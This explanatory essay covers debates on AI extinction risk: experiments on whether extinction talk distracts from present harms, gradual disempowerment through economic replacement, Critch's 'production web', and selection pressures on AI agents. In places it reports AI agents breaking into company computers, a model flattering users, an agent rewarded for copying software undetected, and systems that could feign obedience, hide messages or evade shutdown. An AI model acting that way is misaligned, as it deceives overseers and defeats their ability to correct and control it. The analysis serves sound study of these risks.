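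Price's rule explains why a small risk of extinction deserves attention, but a minister can't use it to decide how to divide a fixed budget. It also doesn't settle whether talk of extinction makes people neglect other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds gaps between them. One premise is that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, but ChatGPT might have caused both. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms.

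The argument returned after the warnings of September 2026. In a New World article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but would rather see urgent laws against fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Marcus also thinks a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

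Like Parmy Olson, Ball objects that saying a model has "gone rogue" draws attention away from the company responsible. The objection is fair, but it weakens the contrast between present and future harms, because agents had already broken into another company's computers and people worried about loss of control want better security too.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance:

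| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would react to the content rather than the writing. Participants then answered questions about various outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

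Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in Study 1 they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

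One result fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the Study 2 result narrowly missed the threshold. In Study 3, which was larger, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily be chance. The experiments therefore support the claim that there is no consistent distraction, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

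The experiments also tested a single brief exposure, whereas critics such as Ball are complaining about years of coverage. The participants came from an online panel balanced for gender and ideology, and the experiments predate both the 2026 incidents and the warnings that followed. More importantly, the main results are ratings, and participants can rate every danger highly without choosing between them. Parliaments and research funds do have to choose, because debating time is limited and a million dollars spent on preventing extinction can't also be spent on studying layoffs.

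The experiments don't show how legislators, regulators, research funders or editors behave under such limits, so the distraction argument could be right about governments even if it is wrong about the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same questions about institutions, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made already documented harms less visible.

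Concern about job losses can also draw attention away from the risk of extinction. A New York Times journalist met Nate Soares in May 2026 and heard his argument about extinction, but did not write about it then because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. The article, which The Star reprinted, appeared only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Some campaigners want to use the public's greater interest in jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost work. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. This approach may win support, but it risks confusing the two harms again. People who join a campaign because they fear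 for their jobs may end up supporting agent-monitoring rules that would not protect those jobs.

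## Could economic replacement itself end human control?

Job losses could lead to a separate harm, the loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people largely because they need people in order to function. If AI supplied the work, taxes and obedience that people supply now, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. People could then gradually lose influence even if no machine revolted or sought power.

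People keep institutions serving their interests partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and to avoid enraging its soldiers' families. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

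### What institutions need people for

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's say in what companies produce.

Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that lets AI decide quickly can take business from one that waits for a manager's approval. Companies can also copy a trained model, unlike a trained accountant, and they pay no payroll tax on software. Expecting automation can itself speed it up, because firms and students are reluctant to invest in skills that a machine may soon have.

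Culture has depended on people too, since ideas needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. An ideology hostile to humanity would no longer face that limit if AI systems could write it, pass it on and act on it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in other companies' models.

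The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its orders. Even a dictator depends on police officers and soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started.

### A state that stops needing its workers

A simple example shows how the pressure on a government could weaken. The figures are invented. A country taxes all income at 30%, and AI then doubles its national income while reducing wages by two-thirds:

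| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital, most of it run by AI | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if wages halve | 9, or 30% of the total | 3, or 5% of the total |

Before the change, a government that let schools and hospitals decay until wages halved would lose almost a third of its revenue. Afterwards, it would lose a twentieth and still have nearly twice as much money as it used to.

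If the same government raised the tax rate to 50%, it could replace all the lost wages and still have twice its original revenue left over. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it fixes the economic problem by relying more heavily on the state when the state has less reason to respond to its citizens.

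They compare such a country to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. Rulers who do not need to tax their citizens can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead. However, Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its workers. Its example therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but doesn't show that they could survive the end of human labour.

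Failures in one area could also spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and a public that has come to like AI companions may oppose restrictions on them. Letting the state regulate AI-made culture would help with one problem but also give it more control over what citizens read. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

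### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells a story called the "production web" about how automated companies might leave people behind. It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does the managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

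The most automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Mining, construction, energy and robotics firms form a self-sufficient network. They give their remaining workers generous retirement packages and replace them, and they sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and a court looking for harm to consumers finds none. Even the companies' directors can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just placating them.

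By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the network for their basic needs and cannot shut it down. The companies gradually stop making things for people, and their activities use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Each company has instructions to produce more, and the network organises itself through their trade, without any plot. Critch compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so no one person steers the group. He also tells a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks automate instead of being bypassed. Both end the same way. Shutting down one company would not help if a competitor took its place, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build systems that care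 about human survival.

The interests of the companies' owners pose a problem for the production web story. Shareholders want returns they can spend, and a company that keeps expanding while its owners run out of food no longer serves their interests. The story therefore still requires misalignment, though a subtle kind, in which software satisfies the directors every quarter while moving further from what they would want in the long run.

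### Selection without a breeder

Competition might also change the machines themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

- **Variation:** AI agents differ from one another.
- **Retention:** new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy or build on what worked.
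- **Differential fitness:** some kinds of agent spread more than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and AI development arguably meets all three. Hendrycks argues that selfish traits could spread, meaning traits that help an agent spread at other people's expense, whether or not it intends anything. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Firms will also replace an agent that is easy to remove sooner than one that is part of everything they do.

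A small advantage in being copied can be enough for one kind of agent to become the majority. If 1% of agents were awkward to switch off, and this gave them 10% more copies in each generation than other agents, they would be a majority after 49 generations. That would take 49 years if companies replaced their agents annually, but only seven weeks if they replaced them daily.

But people do much of the selecting. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) compares AI development to dog breeding. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions as well as evolution in the wild does, so we can't tell from the conditions alone whether selfishness will win. In the example above, the awkward agents would become rarer if buyers noticed and discarded more than one in 11 of them each generation.

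Boudry and Friederich think domesticated machines can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without supervision, would be very dangerous. They also consider the objection that a selfish system might pretend to be obedient until its breeders stopped watching. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain its selfishness.

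Hendrycks raises a simpler problem that this answer misses. Buyers can select only for what they can see, so they may favour systems that appear useful over ones that are. A model that flatters its users could spread this way without any hidden purpose. OpenAI's training also rewarded an agent for copying software it was supposed to recreate, because the scoring did not detect the copying. Human selection therefore protects people only as well as they can inspect the systems they choose, though flattery or cheating on a test falls well short of a drive for power.

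### Who would own the machines?

The main published objection to gradual disempowerment, made in the 2025 critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own the capital even if they stopped earning wages. If AI systems cannot own anything, all the income they produce belongs to people. If they can own property, competition among copies might keep their wages close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The critique predicts extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials holding most of the power. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

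In a comment below the critique, Kulveit replies that property rights are only as strong as the state that enforces them. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the monarch has lost almost all say in how they are spent. People might likewise own companies on paper but be unable to direct them. Owning a share of everything is also hard during a technological upheaval. Another participant noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards selling shares to the public, which would weaken this example, although people with no savings would still struggle to buy them.

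A third participant objected that kings did not lose power through quiet drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne after he too defied Parliament. Later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to these two. If this is the right precedent, people would lose control in something much closer to a revolt. The comparison with kings also suggests that losing power need not mean dying out, since the British royal family is still alive and rich.

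The critic also questions why the people at the top would let themselves be pushed aside. A few dozen politicians and executives control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, the systems would warn them, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. The critic guesses that a world in which AI does what its developers want but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

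Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how institutions work. The person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than controls it, and an AI system that faithfully served the institution would not necessarily serve that person. The critic also tried to write the strongest case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In that case, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, companies stop selling honest AI, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. The critic still doubted that market pressure would be strong enough to suppress every warning.

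Votes, like property, could protect people. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians in many countries compete for their support. This suggests that people can keep political influence after they stop working. The evidence is weaker for a whole population without work, because today's pensioners live among taxpayers and soldiers who are their children and who expect to retire themselves.

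Governments can also restrict companies by law, and they have done so for far less serious reasons than survival. In one version of Critch's story, some governments try this, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster until the stricter countries loosen their rules too. The argument therefore depends on governments failing to agree on common rules even when the danger is obvious.

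### Would people just watch?

A slow process gives people time to notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. They include hardly any organised opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology exists. The alarm of September 2026, when most people had not lost a job or political influence to AI, is a mild example.

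Resistance makes a smooth decline in human control less likely, but it does not guarantee a good result. It could produce sensible laws, or it could lead a frightened government to hand its police and army to AI more quickly. Timing also matters, because a general strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers.

### From lost influence to extinction

Losing influence would not by itself kill people, so proponents must also explain how it could lead to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a contest for resources. Machines and people both need land and energy, and if machines use them more profitably, the machines' owners can outbid people who no longer earn much. Markets might then no longer support the farms and supply chains that keep people alive. In the past, a society that could not feed its people collapsed because it needed them, but an automated economy could carry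 on without them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar scenario as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive. The chart makes the causal claims clear but does not show how often unemployment would lead to starvation. Unemployment benefits, family support and public ownership could all prevent this.

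*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains the most detailed version of this scenario. In it, robots become common in 2027, people befriend them, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons and soon make up most of the world's consumers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops. By then humans are a poor minority, and most of them starve within a few years.

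Critch and Tsimerman classify this as unintentional, but two details complicate that. People pass laws giving the machines the vote and the right to own property, and could decline to. The machines also deliberately kill violent human protesters "as pests". Without these details, the humans in the story would still have a legal claim on the world's wealth and a chance to vote for their own survival.

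Competition alone would take a long time to squeeze out people who own assets. Suppose that machines reinvest all their income, people spend 5% of theirs and reinvest the rest, and each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time the machines' wealth had grown 10,000-fold, people's would have grown about 6,300-fold. People would hold a smaller share of total wealth but could still easily pay for food, unless prices had risen even faster than their wealth.

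People who owned nothing could starve much sooner, but only if nobody with resources chose to feed them. As an economy grows, keeping everyone alive takes a smaller share of it, so even slight concern for human life among those in charge should be enough. A small human elite in charge might let everyone else die, but its own members would survive. Extinction therefore requires control to pass to systems that are almost completely indifferent to people. The argument about a hostile superintelligence depends on the same demanding condition.

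Some proponents are much more confident. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a 50% chance in 2024 that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. Critch's estimate is far higher than typical survey estimates, and it depends on society failing to correct itself for years while it still has courts, elections and armies.

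Falling birth rates might also lead to extinction, more slowly and without poverty. In Čapek's play, births stop before the robots kill anyone, and people who preferred AI companions to human partners might have fewer children. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave falling birth rates out of their analysis. But a population can shrink for centuries before it disappears, which gives people a long time to change their behaviour.

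### Telling replacement from revolt

In a coordinated revolt, AI systems break rules and people try to catch them. In economic replacement, people approve nearly every step. The two would look different from early on:

| | Coordinated revolt | Economic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Agents falsify records, hide messages or keep running after an order to stop | Wages fall as a share of income, and AI makes more decisions that nobody reviews |
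| Response to a shutdown order | The systems evade it | The systems would obey, but nobody can afford to give the order |
| Likely speed | Possibly days, after a period of hiding | Years or decades |
| Main defences | Monitoring, containment and secure computers | Rules on ownership, taxes, voting and competition |

The message boards and break-ins of 2026 resemble, on a small scale, the early signs of a revolt. The labour market in December 2026 shows, at most, the beginning of replacement.

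Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much of what people read comes from other people, and whether laws are becoming too complex to understand. Wages alone could mislead. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do the last ones, so good pay would not prove that people were safe. Falling pay would not prove the theory right either. If work disappeared but people received a secure income from capital, and voters could still remove a government and change its policies, the link between labour and control would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues think.

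A government could test how much control it still has by running a ministry or a power company without AI for a week. If the AI systems tried to prevent the test, that would be evidence of misalignment. If they complied and the service collapsed, people would have lost the practical ability to do without them, even though the systems were obedient.

The two routes could also combine. Machines still need people to keep them running, so even a hostile AI has a reason to keep people alive. If companies automated the whole economy simply to make a profit, they would remove that reason.
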